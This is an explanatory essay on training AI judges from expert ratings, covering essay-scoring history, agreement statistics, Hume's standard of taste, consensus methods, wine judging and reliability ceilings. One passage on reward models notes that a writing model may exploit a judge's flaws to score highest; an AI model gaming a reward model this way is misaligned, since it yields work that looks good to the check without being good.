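# Teaching an AI system a shared standard of quality from expert judgements

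## Quality, expert judgements and how a model is trained on them

Researchers can train a model to judge the quality of work by giving it work that qualified people have already judged. The oldest case, and probably the best studied, is automated essay scoring, in which a program gives essays the marks that human examiners would give.

Suppose an examination board has several thousand student essays, and several examiners have each scored every essay from 0 to 10. Their scores differ somewhat, but they mostly agree on which essays are near the top and which are near the bottom. An examiner asked why one essay earned an 8 and another a 6 often can't fully explain the difference, even though she is confident in it. The board trains a model on the essays and scores, and the model's predictions for new essays come close to the examiners' scores. The model may have learned the examiners' idea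 of a good essay. Or it may have learned that good school essays tend to be long and well spelled, which is true in most sets of school essays but isn't what any examiner means by good.

An expert judgement is a score, grade, choice or accept/reject decision from a person qualified in the field. The examiners' scores are one example. The standard of quality is whatever these judgements of better and worse have in common.

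Some aspects of quality can be checked without expert judgement. A programmer can write tests that show whether a sorting program returns its list in order, but no such test exists for the argument of an essay or the promise of a research idea. A single piece of work often has both kinds of quality. Anyone with a dictionary can check an essay's spelling, and a program may pass every test yet be so tangled that experienced programmers refuse to maintain it. Medical scans are an intermediate case, since a biopsy or the later course of the illness sometimes shows which reading was right. When a check exists, it can correct the experts as well as the model. Without one, the main evidence that a model's score is right is that experts would have given the same score, so it matters a great deal how researchers collect expert judgements and measure the model's agreement with them.

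### Three forms of judgement

Scores on a scale show roughly how much better one essay is than another, but they also reflect the examiner's habits. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, attribute differences between raters' scores either to raters perceiving different quality in the item or to their reading the steps of the scale differently. One examiner may give a 6 where another gives a 7, even though both would rank every essay in the same order.

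Asking the examiner to choose between two items avoids the second problem. She reads two essays and names the better one, so it no longer matters how she uses the numbers from 0 to 10. But each choice carries little information. It doesn't show whether the winner was far better or barely better, or whether either essay was any good. The number of possible pairs also grows quickly, with 45 for just ten essays.

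Journals, funding bodies and admissions offices make accept/reject decisions as part of their ordinary work, so there are large records of them. Each decision reflects both the quality of the item and a threshold, which often depends on how many places there are. If the examination board gives a prize to every essay it thinks worthy, up to twenty, an essay that wins in a weak year might lose in a strong one.

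### From judgements to a model

Before training, the model takes the text of an essay and returns a score that is close to useless. Suppose it returns 4.5 for an essay that the examiners scored 7 on average. That average is the training target, the label the model should reproduce. The error is 2.5 points, and its square is 6.25. The training procedure then shifts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, slightly in the direction that would have reduced the squared error, and moves on to the next essay. After many passes through the collection, the predictions are close to the targets, and the developers test the model on essays they kept out of training.

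If a model cannot distinguish two essays that examiners scored 6 and 8, it minimises total squared error by predicting 7 for both. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) makes the general point that a model that minimises squared error estimates the average score that essays of a given kind receive. If the examiners' individual errors are independent and average out to zero, the model in effect learns to predict the "true score", which is the average an essay would get from all qualified raters. The true score can still be wrong, because averaging does not remove a mistaken taste that all the raters share.

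The other forms of judgement need small changes. For choices, the model scores both essays, and training widens the gap in favour of the one the examiner preferred. For accept/reject decisions, the model returns a probability of acceptance. In every case the error depends only on the model's output and the experts' verdict, not on the examiners' reasons. A model that follows the argument and a model that counts long words therefore have the same error if they return the same numbers.

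A model trained this way on expert judgements is a learned judge. A prompted judge is a general language model that scores the essay by following written instructions, often with a rubric (a written list of criteria), without any training on these examiners' scores. The learned judge is trained on many verdicts without explanations, while the prompted judge relies on the explanations that somebody managed to write down and whatever it learned from its general training on human text. A learned judge could pick up tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words, from the verdicts, but there is no obvious way to write that knowledge into a rubric. The distinction is somewhat less sharp in practice, because developers can include a few scored essays in a prompted judge's instructions.

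Scoring essays is also a different task from writing them. A judge that ranks essays perfectly has only ever produced scores, so there is no reason to expect it to write a good essay. Developers can use a learned judge's scores to train another model or select among its outputs, in which case the judge is a reward model. This use is more demanding because the writing model may come to produce essays unlike any that the examiners marked, and a flaw in the judge that did no harm on ordinary student work can then determine which essay scores highest.

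### Measuring agreement

Researchers use the same statistics to compare a model with an examiner and to compare two examiners with each other. Ten essays are enough to show how they work:

| Essay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Examiner B | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 8 |

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which the two scores are identical. The examiners match on essays 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8, so their agreement is 50%. This measure treats a small difference, such as the 3 and the 4 on the first essay, the same as a large one, such as a 3 and a 10.

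Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. Here it is 0.87. Correlation is not affected by the general level of the marks. If examiner B took two points off every essay, it would still be 0.87, although the two examiners would no longer give any essay the same mark. Spearman's version uses only the rank order of the scores.

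Cohen's kappa asks how far exact agreement exceeds what chance would produce. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* gives the recipe for any number of categories: for each possible score, multiply the share of items to which one rater gave it by the share to which the other gave it, and add up the products. Examiner A gave a 6 to two essays in ten and examiner B to three in ten, so if each had dealt out their own marks at random, both would give a 6 to the same essay with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The score 7 also contributes 0.06. The scores 4 and 5 contribute 0.02 each and the score 8 contributes 0.01, while 3 and 9 add nothing because B never used them. Chance agreement is therefore 0.17, and

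κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.50 − 0.17) / (1 − 0.17) = 0.33 / 0.83 ≈ 0.40.

The examiners have covered 40% of the distance between chance and perfect agreement.

Chance agreement is much higher with only two categories. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, describe a hypothetical case in which two obstetricians sort 20 recordings of fetal heart rate into normal and abnormal. They agree on 17, or 85%. One calls 30% of the recordings abnormal and the other 45%, so they would agree on about 52% by chance alone, and kappa is 0.69. Chance agreement rises further when one verdict is much more common than the other. If two editors each accept one manuscript in ten, entirely at random, they will still agree on 82% of manuscripts, nearly all of them rejections. Because kappa depends heavily on how common each verdict is, Geijer and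 colleagues warn against comparing its values between studies except in broad terms.

Ordinary kappa still counts an 8 against a 6 as no better than an 8 against a 0. The quadratic-weighted form, the usual yardstick in essay scoring, corrects this by weighting each disagreement by the square of its size. *DSBench* (2024), a collection of data-science tasks, includes the rules of an essay-scoring contest that define it as

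κ = 1 − Σ w O / Σ w E, with w = (i − j)² / (N − 1)².

Here i and j are the two scores, N is the number of possible scores, O counts how often each pair of scores occurred, and E is the count expected if the two sets of scores were unrelated. For the ten essays, the squared gaps add up to 8, an average of 0.8. Pairing each of A's scores with each of B's gives an average squared gap of 4.6. The divisor (N − 1)² appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels, leaving 1 − 0.8/4.6 ≈ 0.83. Essay 9, which scored 8 and 6, accounts for half of the observed disagreement. Unlike correlation, the measure falls when one examiner is consistently harsher. Subtracting two points from each of B's scores lowers it to 0.44.

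The same twenty marks yield 50%, 0.87, 0.40 or 0.83 depending on the measure, so saying that a model reaches "0.8 agreement" means little without naming the measure. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) follows a common convention of treating quadratic-weighted kappa values above 0.70 as substantial agreement and values above 0.80 as strong. By that convention the two examiners agree strongly, though half their marks differ. The convention also doesn't account for how much the essays vary. Without essays 1, 2, 9 and 10, the average squared gap between the examiners' marks shrinks from 0.80 to 0.33, yet quadratic-weighted kappa falls to 0.75, because the remaining essays are more alike and the marks would be closer by chance. Albatarni and Elsayed, in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*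 (2026), report unstable or misleading values under certain dataset sizes, score ranges and imbalances between score classes.

Two other measures can be used with larger groups of raters. *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* describes Krippendorff's alpha as a chance-corrected measure that can be used with two or more raters, any type of scale and missing scores. The intraclass correlation estimates the reliability of either a single rater's scores or the average of several raters' scores. Reliability here means the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items rather than from rater error.

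### From word counts to language-model judges

Ellis Page started Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. He coined two terms in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967). A "trin" is an intrinsic quality that a human judge cares about, such as apt choice of words. A "prox" is something a computer can measure that tends to go along with a trin, such as the proportion of uncommon words. At least four teachers judged each of 272 high-school essays, and the program measured 30 proxes in each. Average word length correlated with the teachers' judgements at 0.51, the number of commas at 0.34 and essay length at 0.32. A weighted sum of all 30 proxes correlated with them at 0.71.

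Page then fitted the weights on 138 essays and applied them to 138 others by different students. He printed the correlations among five judges, four teachers and the computer, under the title "Which One is the Computer?" All ten correlations lie between 0.44 and 0.61, and a reader cannot tell from the table which judge is the computer. Yet Page acknowledged that the program largely ignored word order. Most of its counts would stay the same if the words in each sentence were shuffled. In 1967 a program could already agree with a teacher about as well as another teacher did, without access to what an essay argued.

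In a second experiment, Page had eight teachers rate each of 256 essays on separate traits. The same 30 counts correlated at 0.71 with the ratings for creativity and at 0.69 with those for mechanics. Commas and word lengths do not measure originality, so presumably the students who wrote original essays also used longer words, or the teachers' general impression of an essay influenced their rating of every trait.

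The field relied on hand-built features of this kind for decades. According to Education Week (1995), researchers tuned a later version of Page's program on 1,014 essays from a teacher-licensing test, out of 1,314 that at least two human judges had scored. *Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Context* (2025) dates the Intelligent Essay Assessor, which scored essays in undergraduate courses, to 1997, and the first commercial use of the Educational Testing Service's e-rater to February 1999. E-rater added measures of grammar, usage and discourse. *Cost-efficient generative AI summarization for scalable automated essay scoring in educational assessment* (2026) puts the correlation of such systems with human raters above 0.70 in standardised tests.

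In the 2010s neural networks began to replace the hand-built features, because they learn useful features from the text themselves. Fine-tuning became the standard method. Developers take a language model such as BERT, already trained on a large body of general text, and train it further on scored essays. Uto ran such a model on a public collection of essays on eight topics, each scored by two raters. Quadratic-weighted kappa averaged 0.754 between the two raters and 0.752 between the model and their combined score. This comparison slightly favors the model, because a combined score contains less noise than a single rater's and is easier to match. Neither figure should be judged against 1, because rater error would keep even a perfect predictor of the true score below that.

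The newest approach is the prompted judge, which needs few scored essays or none. Uto notes that studies have still tended to find that fine-tuned models perform better when scored essays are plentiful. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested 11 language models as prompted judges in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*. They used 20 collections of human judgements, ranging from translation quality to the safety of medical answers, and wherever possible gave the models the same instructions that the human judges had received. GPT-4o was one of the two best models on categories, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.28, and the best on graded scales, with an average Spearman's correlation of 0.50. Its results varied enormously from one collection to the next. Newer models have since replaced all 11, so these figures are out of date.

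On graded scales, every model's judgements correlated better with those of non-experts than with those of experts, a pattern that may also hold for later models. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest, and label as speculation, that non-experts rely on surface features that language models also pick up easily, while experts apply stricter criteria from their field. That would fit the idea that experts bring something to the task that the written instructions leave out. But the expert and non-expert judgements came largely from different collections, so the experts may have had harder material to judge.

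## What it means for experts to share a standard

Two examiners who give an essay the same mark may value the same things in it. They may also have matched by luck, or both may favour neat handwriting. Agreement is some evidence of a shared standard, but how much depends on who the judges are and on the pattern of their disagreements.

### The joint verdict of good judges

The philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), asked how one person's taste can be better than another's if beauty is a matter of feeling. He thought people disagree about taste more than their words suggest. Everyone praises elegance in writing and condemns coldness, but when critics discuss particular books, they turn out to mean different things by those words. Similarly, ten examiners may all accept "clear and original" as a criterion in a rubric and each apply it differently.

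Hume then sets out a sceptical argument, which he accepts only in part. A belief refers to something outside the mind, so only one of a thousand different opinions about a matter of fact is true, whereas a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself, so a thousand different feelings about one poem can all be right. Hume agrees that beauty belongs to the feeling and is not a quality in the poem, but he doesn't accept that all tastes are therefore equal. Anyone who ranked John Ogilby, a minor poet, with Milton would seem as absurd as someone who thought a pond was as large as the ocean. Tastes seem equal only when the works being compared are close in merit.

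Hume argues that human minds are alike enough for certain qualities in a work to please and others to displease. He points to Homer, who pleased readers in Athens and Rome and still pleased readers in Paris and London two thousand years later, after religion, government and language had all changed. But these qualities can be faint or mixed up with others, and a reader has to be in good condition to respond to them, just as a man with a fever doesn't trust his own palate. So when two readers disagree, one of them may be in a worse position to judge.

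Hume gives five marks of a good judge. Delicacy is the ability to notice small or hidden qualities. Practice is long experience with the kind of work being judged, including more than one reading of the work itself. Comparison means having seen enough examples, good and bad, to know how much praise a work deserves. A judge free of prejudice adopts the viewpoint of the audience the author wrote for, and ignores whether the author is a friend. Good sense lets a judge see how the parts of a work serve its purpose. Few people have all five, and the joint verdict of those who do "is the true standard of taste and beauty".

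Hume illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a barrel of wine. Both call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. The company laughs at both until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume adds that the kinsmen's palates would have been just as fine if nobody had emptied the barrel, though it would have been harder to prove. He doesn't specify whether judges should reach their "joint verdict" by averaging, voting or talking it over. In the story, a vote among everyone who tasted the wine would have rejected the leather and the iron, while a conversation between the kinsmen might have led them to the key.

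Hume thought that even good judges would disagree somewhat, because they differ in temperament and in the customs of their time and country. He called this disagreement blameless. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and no standard can settle which preference is right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Aesthetics*, commentators disagree about whether the true judges are ideal critics who never differ or real people with preferences they can't shed. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume’s Standard of Taste* (2024) takes the second view furthest, arguing that the joint verdict is the standard because it includes the blameless differences, not because the judges converge. On that reading, the spread of scores on an essay can be part of the standard, and averaging the scores loses that information.

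### How to recognise a good judge

The best-known objection is that the argument is circular. *Not Circular* (Windsor, 2023) takes the objection's usual wording from the philosopher Peter Kivy: good works are those that good critics approve, good critics are those with the five qualities, and critics with the five qualities are those who approve good works. The same problem arises in recruiting raters. The board wants the examiners' scores because it can't say which essays are good, but it also wants to hire only examiners who can tell which essays are good.

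Kivy's own reply is that most of the marks can be observed elsewhere. People show good sense and freedom from prejudice in ordinary life, and Kivy thought that delicacy would also show in how strongly they respond to events in general. Only practice and comparison would then depend on knowing which works are good. Windsor accepts this for good sense and freedom from prejudice but not for delicacy, because being easily moved by life is no sign of an eye for painting. Jeffrey Wieand argued that the circle affects only whether anyone can identify the true judges, who may exist anyway. That seems correct, but it doesn't much help someone who needs to find them, and Windsor adds that it leaves no reason to believe in the standard at all. James Noxon thought the circle was accurate history, since connoisseurs preserve great works and earn their name by appreciating them. But a history of who came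 to be trusted doesn't show that anyone should trust them.

Windsor's solution is to use the test of time, since critics can identify works that have pleased many ages and countries without knowing who the true judges are. They can then draw general rules from those works about what pleases and what jars. A candidate judge shows delicacy by noticing the same qualities in other works where they are less obvious. For example, one disciple's far hand in Caravaggio's *Supper at Emmaus* is too large for its distance, and a viewer who notices this without help has given some evidence of delicacy.

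This removes the logical circle. But the evidence is less independent than it looks, since which works survive depends partly on which ones earlier critics thought worth copying and hanging. Windsor also concedes that the test is slow and erratic. Caravaggio fell out of favour in the mid-seventeenth century and came back only in the early twentieth. A new research idea or essay has no such history, but the procedure still carries over. An exam board can try out its examiners on old essays whose standing is no longer disputed, then rely on the examiners who judge those well to mark new essays.

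### Agreement without criteria

In 1982 the psychologist Teresa Amabile turned a similar idea into a laboratory method, the consensual assessment technique. *A scattered CAT* (Cseh and Jeffries, 2019) reports that she defined a product as creative to the extent that people who know the domain independently agree it is. She believed that these people acquire a shared sense of what is creative through education and experience, and that this sense is largely tacit.

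*Consensual Assessment* (Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller, 2011) describes the procedure. People first make something in response to an open-ended task, such as a collage or a short poem. Judges then rate the products separately, without conferring, each in a different random order. They compare the products with one another rather than with the masterpieces of the field, since nearly everything would score at the bottom by that comparison. The researchers give the judges no definition of creativity and no training, because agreement among judges who had been taught a definition would show that the teaching worked, not that they shared a standard beforehand. When the technique is new to a task, the judges also rate technical skill and, where it makes sense, beauty, so that the researchers can check whether the judges mean more by "creative" than "good".

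The researchers compute the judges' agreement only afterwards. *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2008) gives typical reliabilities above 0.70, often in the 0.90s. These figures describe the reliability of the whole panel's average rating, which rises with the panel's size, so they can be high even when any two judges agree quite weakly.

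Kaufman and colleagues tested whether the judges have to be experts. They collected 205 three-line poems on science-fiction themes from students, who had about ten minutes to write them. Ten published poets and 106 other students then rated the poems for creativity from 1 to 6. The reliability of the poets' average rating was 0.83. The reliability of the students' average was higher, at 0.94, but only because there were so many of them. Ten students would have reached about 0.58. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.33 between two poets' ratings and about 0.12 between two students'.

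The two groups' average ratings correlated at only 0.22. Rater noise can't explain the low correlation, because both averages were fairly reliable and correcting for the remaining noise would raise it only to about 0.25. The students weakly shared a standard, but it was mostly different from the poets'. They also gave higher ratings, with a mean of 4.47 against the poets' 3.09, but that comparison is less certain because the paper lists a highest student average of 6.88 on a scale that ended at 6. This may come from how the researchers filled in missing ratings.

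Poetry may be an extreme case. In the studies that Cseh and Jeffries review, novices and professional critics ranked films in much the same order, though the critics gave lower marks, and gifted young writers agreed well with established ones about poems and stories. People with intermediate training could stand in for experts on a writing task but not on an engineering design task. In Amabile's early work, artists rating collages agreed with one another no more closely than non-artists did, perhaps because almost everyone has made a collage. In one of her first studies, of collages by 22 girls, each group of judges was reasonably consistent, but Kaufman and colleagues report that artists' ratings correlated with art teachers' at 0.65 and with psychologists' at 0.44. Agreement within a group therefore isn't enough, because the standard depends to some extent on which group the researcher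 chooses.

### Estimating the judges and the answers together

An anthropologist studying an unfamiliar culture may ask people a list of questions without knowing the right answers or who is well informed. An examination board is in the same position when it asks examiners whether each essay deserves to pass. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) presents cultural consensus theory, which estimates the right answers and how well informed each person is, using only the pattern of agreement among their answers.

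Suppose there is a single correct list of answers, the answer key. Each examiner has a competence D, the probability that she knows the answer to any given question. When she doesn't know, she guesses, and on a yes/no question she is right half the time. Examiners 1 and 2 both know the answer with probability D₁D₂, and then they are bound to agree. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing and they agree half the time. The share of questions m on which they match is therefore

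m = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/2, which rearranges to D₁D₂ = 2m − 1.

Agreement, corrected for guessing, is the product of the two competences.

With three examiners, we can calculate each one's competence from how often each pair agrees, without knowing which essays deserved to pass. Say A and B match on 86% of essays, A and C on 77%, and B and C on 74%. The corrected figures are 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. The square of A's competence is 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81, so A's competence is 0.9, which makes B's 0.8 and C's 0.6. We then decide which essays should pass by a vote that gives more weight to better examiners. Here, B and C together outvote A, but two examiners with C's competence would not.

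This avoids Hume's circle because it identifies the good judges and the good works at the same time. It assumes that there is one answer key, that the examiners answer independently, and that each examiner's competence is the same for every question. If two examiners trained under the same eccentric chief, their answers will match more often than their competence warrants, and the model will overestimate their competence.

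With more examiners, it is possible to test whether they share one answer key. Six examiners form 15 pairs, so if they share a key, their six competences should reproduce all 15 agreements. Factor analysis, which finds how many separate patterns a table of agreements contains, shows how well they do. By the usual rule, a single key is plausible if the strongest pattern's eigenvalue, a measure of its strength, is at least three times the next one's and no competence is negative. The same people can share a standard for one question about a set of items but not for another. In one of the paper's own examples, women in urban Guatemala sorted diseases by whether they were contagious and by whether they called for "hot" or "cold" remedies. Their answers about contagion fitted one key, but their answers about hot and cold did not.

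For scores on a scale, the theory uses correlations instead of matches, and a judge's competence is the correlation between that judge's scores and the shared standard. On this reading, Page's table of four teachers and a computer could reflect a single standard with which each judge correlates at roughly 0.7, and the computer would count as a competent member of the panel. The theory measures only whether a judge's verdicts agree with everyone else's.

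### Four situations that agreement can reflect

A panel's scores could come from one standard with some noise, from two schools of thought with different standards, from no standard, or from a bias that everyone shares. The table shows how much agreement to expect in each case when six examiners pass or fail essays. Except in the case with no standard, each examiner has a competence of 0.8 in the answer key she follows.

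| Situation | How often two examiners agree | What a larger panel's majority gives |
|---|---|---|
| One standard with noise | 82% for every pair | A closer approach to the standard |
| Two schools with unrelated keys | 82% within a school, 50% across | The larger school's verdict, or a tie |
| No standard | 50% for every pair | An arbitrary result |
| Shared bias | 82% for every pair | A closer approach to the biased standard |

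Average agreement is a poor way to tell two schools from one weak panel. If the two schools have three members each, the average over all pairs is 63%. Six examiners with one standard and a competence of about 0.5 would produce the same average. More examiners would help the weak panel, but they wouldn't reconcile the schools. The poets and the students in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment were close to being two schools, and pooling their ratings would have given a ranking that neither group held. A model trained on pooled scores of this kind learns a mixture of the two standards.

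The one-factor test detects two schools whose keys are unrelated, because it then finds two patterns of equal strength. Real schools seldom differ that much. Suppose three examiners care most about argument and three about style, and their keys agree on 80% of essays. The strongest pattern is then four times as strong as the next, so the panel passes. Two equal schools pass the three-to-one rule whenever their keys agree on more than three-quarters of the questions, and the disputed essays are often the ones a board most wants help with. When the schools are unequal, the model's estimated key is closer to the larger school's, and members of the smaller school get low competence scores. Those scores don't distinguish examiners who are outnumbered from examiners who are bad at the job. Later versions of the theory, such as Anders and Batchelder's in 2012, allow for several keys.

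When judges share no standard, it helps to know whether they are guessing or each have a consistent taste of their own. Giving the same judge the same item twice will show which, while comparing different judges won't.

When experts share a bias, their scores look exactly like those of a sound panel. Suppose every examiner unknowingly gives extra marks for neat handwriting. If the standard of quality is whatever the judgements have in common, that standard includes neat handwriting. Calling this preference a bias requires a reason from outside the scores. The examiners might disown it once they learned of it, a typed copy of the same essay might get a different mark, or, in some fields, later outcomes might reveal the mistake. This is why Hume's list includes freedom from prejudice, but a prejudice that a whole profession shares is the hardest kind for its members to notice. Kaufman and colleagues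 concede that judges using their own technique may agree closely and still apply inappropriate standards.

### Wine judges

Wine tasting casts doubt on the idea that experience proves a judge has a standard. Robert Hodgson's *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a Major U.S. Wine Competition* (2008) reported a test that ran at one competition from 2005 to 2008. Each year, between 65 and 70 expert judges tasted flights of 30 wines in panels of four. Each flight included three samples poured from the same bottle, and the judges didn't know which they were.

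About one judge in ten placed all three samples of the same wine within a single medal group. Another one in ten sometimes gave the same wine anything from bronze to gold. Hodgson also analysed each panel's scores and found that differences between the wines were the only significant influence on the awards in about half the panels.

The judges contradicted their own judgements, so a split between two schools of taste can't explain the results. The setting may partly explain them, since Hume asked for a calm mind and full attention, and both are hard to maintain through thirty wines in a row. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked, so they may still share a coarse standard that separates faulty wine from sound wine but gives little guidance among the good ones. If so, larger panels and repeated tastings would reveal it.

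Hodgson's 2009 comparison of 13 American competitions also makes it harder to defend the idea that judges share even a weak standard for the best wines. A gold medal at one competition did not raise a wine's chance of gold at another. Each award already combines several people's opinions, so even a slight shared preference should have made gold at one competition somewhat predictive of gold at another. Perhaps the differences among the best wines are too small for anyone to taste reliably in these conditions. In any case, long practice had not given these judges a shared standard that could be learned from their medals.

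### Is a standard found or made?

Hume thought that good judges discover a standard already fixed by human nature. Daniel Ho's *Does Peer Review Work?* (2017) shows how much of a working standard can come from the people who apply it. Ho studied food-safety inspectors in the health department for Seattle and King County, who all worked from the same written code. He and the department randomly assigned half of them to more than four months of peer review, in which pairs of inspectors visited restaurants together, recorded violations separately and then discussed where they differed.

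The inspectors disagreed 60% of the time when looking at identical conditions, so the written code had not given them a common standard in practice. The department used the disagreements to find the most troublesome items in the code, and worked out guidance on them in weekly meetings. Ho then compared more than 28,000 inspections that members of both groups had carried out alone. Peer review raised the number of violations inspectors recorded by 17 to 19% and appeared to make different inspectors' results more alike.

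Some of this was probably discovery. Whether a refrigerator is cold enough is a matter of fact, and an inspector who has watched a colleague check may start checking too. Some of it was probably convention, where the code allowed two readings and the group settled on one. The results can't separate the two because nobody had an independent list of the true violations. A higher count could mean that inspectors noticed more violations or just that they applied the code more strictly. Either way, a model trained on reports from before the trial would have learned a somewhat different standard than one trained on reports from afterwards.

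Ho's inspectors relied on discussion, which a health department needs because it owes every restaurant the same treatment. Amabile's technique forbids it, since a researcher who wants to know whether experts already share a standard has to keep them apart. People who collect training data often have raters discuss examples until agreement improves, then report the improved figure. That figure shows that the raters can apply a common standard, but it is weak evidence that the wider profession holds it. Peer reviewers in science also often disagree, and they usually have much less chance to agree on how to interpret their criteria.

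### Who counts as an expert

An expert is therefore better defined as someone whose training or practice gives good reason, apart from her verdicts on the items in question, to think she can tell better from worse in that kind of work. Agreeing with other experts isn't enough. The expertise also has to fit the particular kind of work. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that science teachers might judge a school science fair better than Nobel laureates, because they know what children's projects are usually like. Amabile's group also relaxed its early demand for experts. Hennessey and colleagues ask only that judges be familiar enough with a domain to have formed implicit criteria. Children can meet this requirement for collages, but few people can for physics.

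Weiss and Shanteau, in *Empirical Assessment of Expertise* (2003), proposed a test of expertise that needs no answer key. It divides how much a judge's ratings differ between items by how much they differ when the judge rates the same item again. Many of Hodgson's wine judges would do badly on it, whatever their credentials. A judge with a consistent prejudice would do well, so the test is safer for ruling people out than for confirming their expertise.

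People who build machine-learning datasets mostly choose experts by their credentials. For *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Gulshan and colleagues (2016) had 54 American ophthalmologists and senior trainees grade retinal photographs, with three to seven grading each image. *GPQA* (Rein and colleagues, 2023), a set of difficult science questions, counted people as experts if they had or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field. A credential is independent of the items, as the definition requires, but it may have little to do with the particular judgement. For example, a doctorate in chemistry is better evidence that someone can do chemistry than that she can pick the more promising of two research proposals.

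Other builders select judges who agree with them. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to compare answers from OpenAI's models. They chose applicants partly by how closely their rankings matched the researchers' own. This is an example of Kivy's circle, because the researchers' taste helped decide whose taste would count. The screening seems to have done little for consistency. The contractors who passed it agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, while a separate group from the same suppliers, hired without the screening, agreed on about 77%.

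A third approach uses no named experts. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Hume's joint verdict and treats citations of scientific papers as the verdict of a research community. The team built 720,341 pairs of papers matched by field and date, and labelled the paper with significantly more citations in each pair as the better one. But Hume's verdict came from the few people with all five marks, whereas anyone who publishes can cite, and researchers cite papers because they are convenient, famous or wrong as well as because they are good. Citations are closer to Hume's test of time, although Homer had been admired for two thousand years and many of these papers are only a few years old.

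## How expert agreement limits what can be measured and learned

Even carefully chosen experts will disagree about some items, and researchers often treat the level of agreement between experts as the best any model could do. On this view, if two examiners' marks correlate at 0.64, a model that reaches 0.64 has learned all there is to learn. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) write in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* that disagreement among doctors "sets a structural ceiling on performance". Uto notes that earlier essay-scoring papers often used the agreement between two human raters as their reference value.

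A model's measured agreement with one expert has a ceiling, which is higher than the agreement between two experts. When two examiners mark the same essay, their marks differ because both make errors. A perfect model makes no errors, so its marks differ from an examiner's only because of the examiner's errors.

### Deriving the ceiling

Uto works out the size of this effect with classical test theory, a branch of statistics that treats every score as a true score plus an error. Examiner j's mark for essay i is

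Xᵢⱼ = Tᵢ + eᵢⱼ.

The theory assumes that the errors average out to zero, that they are unrelated to the essay's quality, and that one examiner's error on an essay does not help predict another's.

Under these assumptions, the variance of the marks is the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the errors. The reliability of a single rater, r₁, is the share of the marks' variance that comes from the true scores. Suppose the true scores of the board's essays have a variance of 4, and each examiner's errors have a variance of 2.25, so a typical error is about 1.5 points. Then r₁ = 4 / 6.25 = 0.64. This is also the correlation between two examiners' marks, because the true score is the only thing the marks have in common.

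If the board averages the marks of k examiners, some of the errors cancel and the error variance falls to 2.25/k. The reliability of the average is

R = k r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) r₁),

which psychologists know as the Spearman–Brown formula. For two examiners it gives 0.78.

Now take a model that predicts every true score exactly. Its correlation with the examiners' average is the covariance of the two divided by the product of their standard deviations. The covariance is just the variance of the true scores, since the errors are unrelated to them, and the whole expression reduces to

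ceiling = √R.

In the example, the perfect model correlates at 0.80 with a single examiner and at 0.88 with the average of two.

A second useful level belongs to a scorer that is exactly as accurate as one human rater. It also tracks the true score, but it adds independent errors of its own, as large as an examiner's. Its correlation with the average is

human-like level = √(r₁ R),

or 0.71 for two examiners.

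The agreement between two examiners, r₁, can't be higher than √(r₁R) or √R. Averaging never lowers reliability under these assumptions, so R is at least as large as r₁. Since r₁ = √(r₁ × r₁), it follows that r₁ ≤ √(r₁R) ≤ √R. In the example, these three values are 0.64, 0.71 and 0.88. A model that correlates with the two examiners' average at 0.64 therefore still has a lot of room to improve, and is less accurate than a third examiner would be, at 0.71.

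Essay researchers usually report quadratic-weighted kappa, so Uto converts the correlations with an approximation. Kappa is roughly the correlation multiplied by 2s₁s₂ / (s₁² + s₂² + (m₁ − m₂)²), where the m's are the means of the two sets of scores and the s's are their standard deviations. The fraction equals 1 when both sets have the same mean and spread, and is smaller otherwise. Developers can adjust a model's scores to match the mean and spread of the targets, so the model's maximum kappa stays close to √R. Examiners' scores are not adjusted this way, so a difference in harshness lowers the kappa between two examiners further.

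### Simulated and real essays

To check the algebra, Uto generated true scores for 1,000 imaginary essays on a scale from 0 to 10, then produced marks from two raters by adding random errors, rounding, and cutting off anything outside the scale. He repeated this 100 times at each of five levels of error. With a typical error of one point, the raters' kappa with each other was 0.90, and the kappa between the true scores and the raters' average was 0.96. With a typical error of three points, the raters' kappa with each other fell to 0.48, but the kappa between the true scores and the raters' average was still 0.80, close to the 0.81 the formula had predicted.

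The noisier the raters, the more their agreement understates what a model could achieve. The simulation shows that rounding and a limited scale, which the algebra ignores, make little difference. It can't show that real raters satisfy the theory's assumptions, because Uto built the simulated raters to satisfy them.

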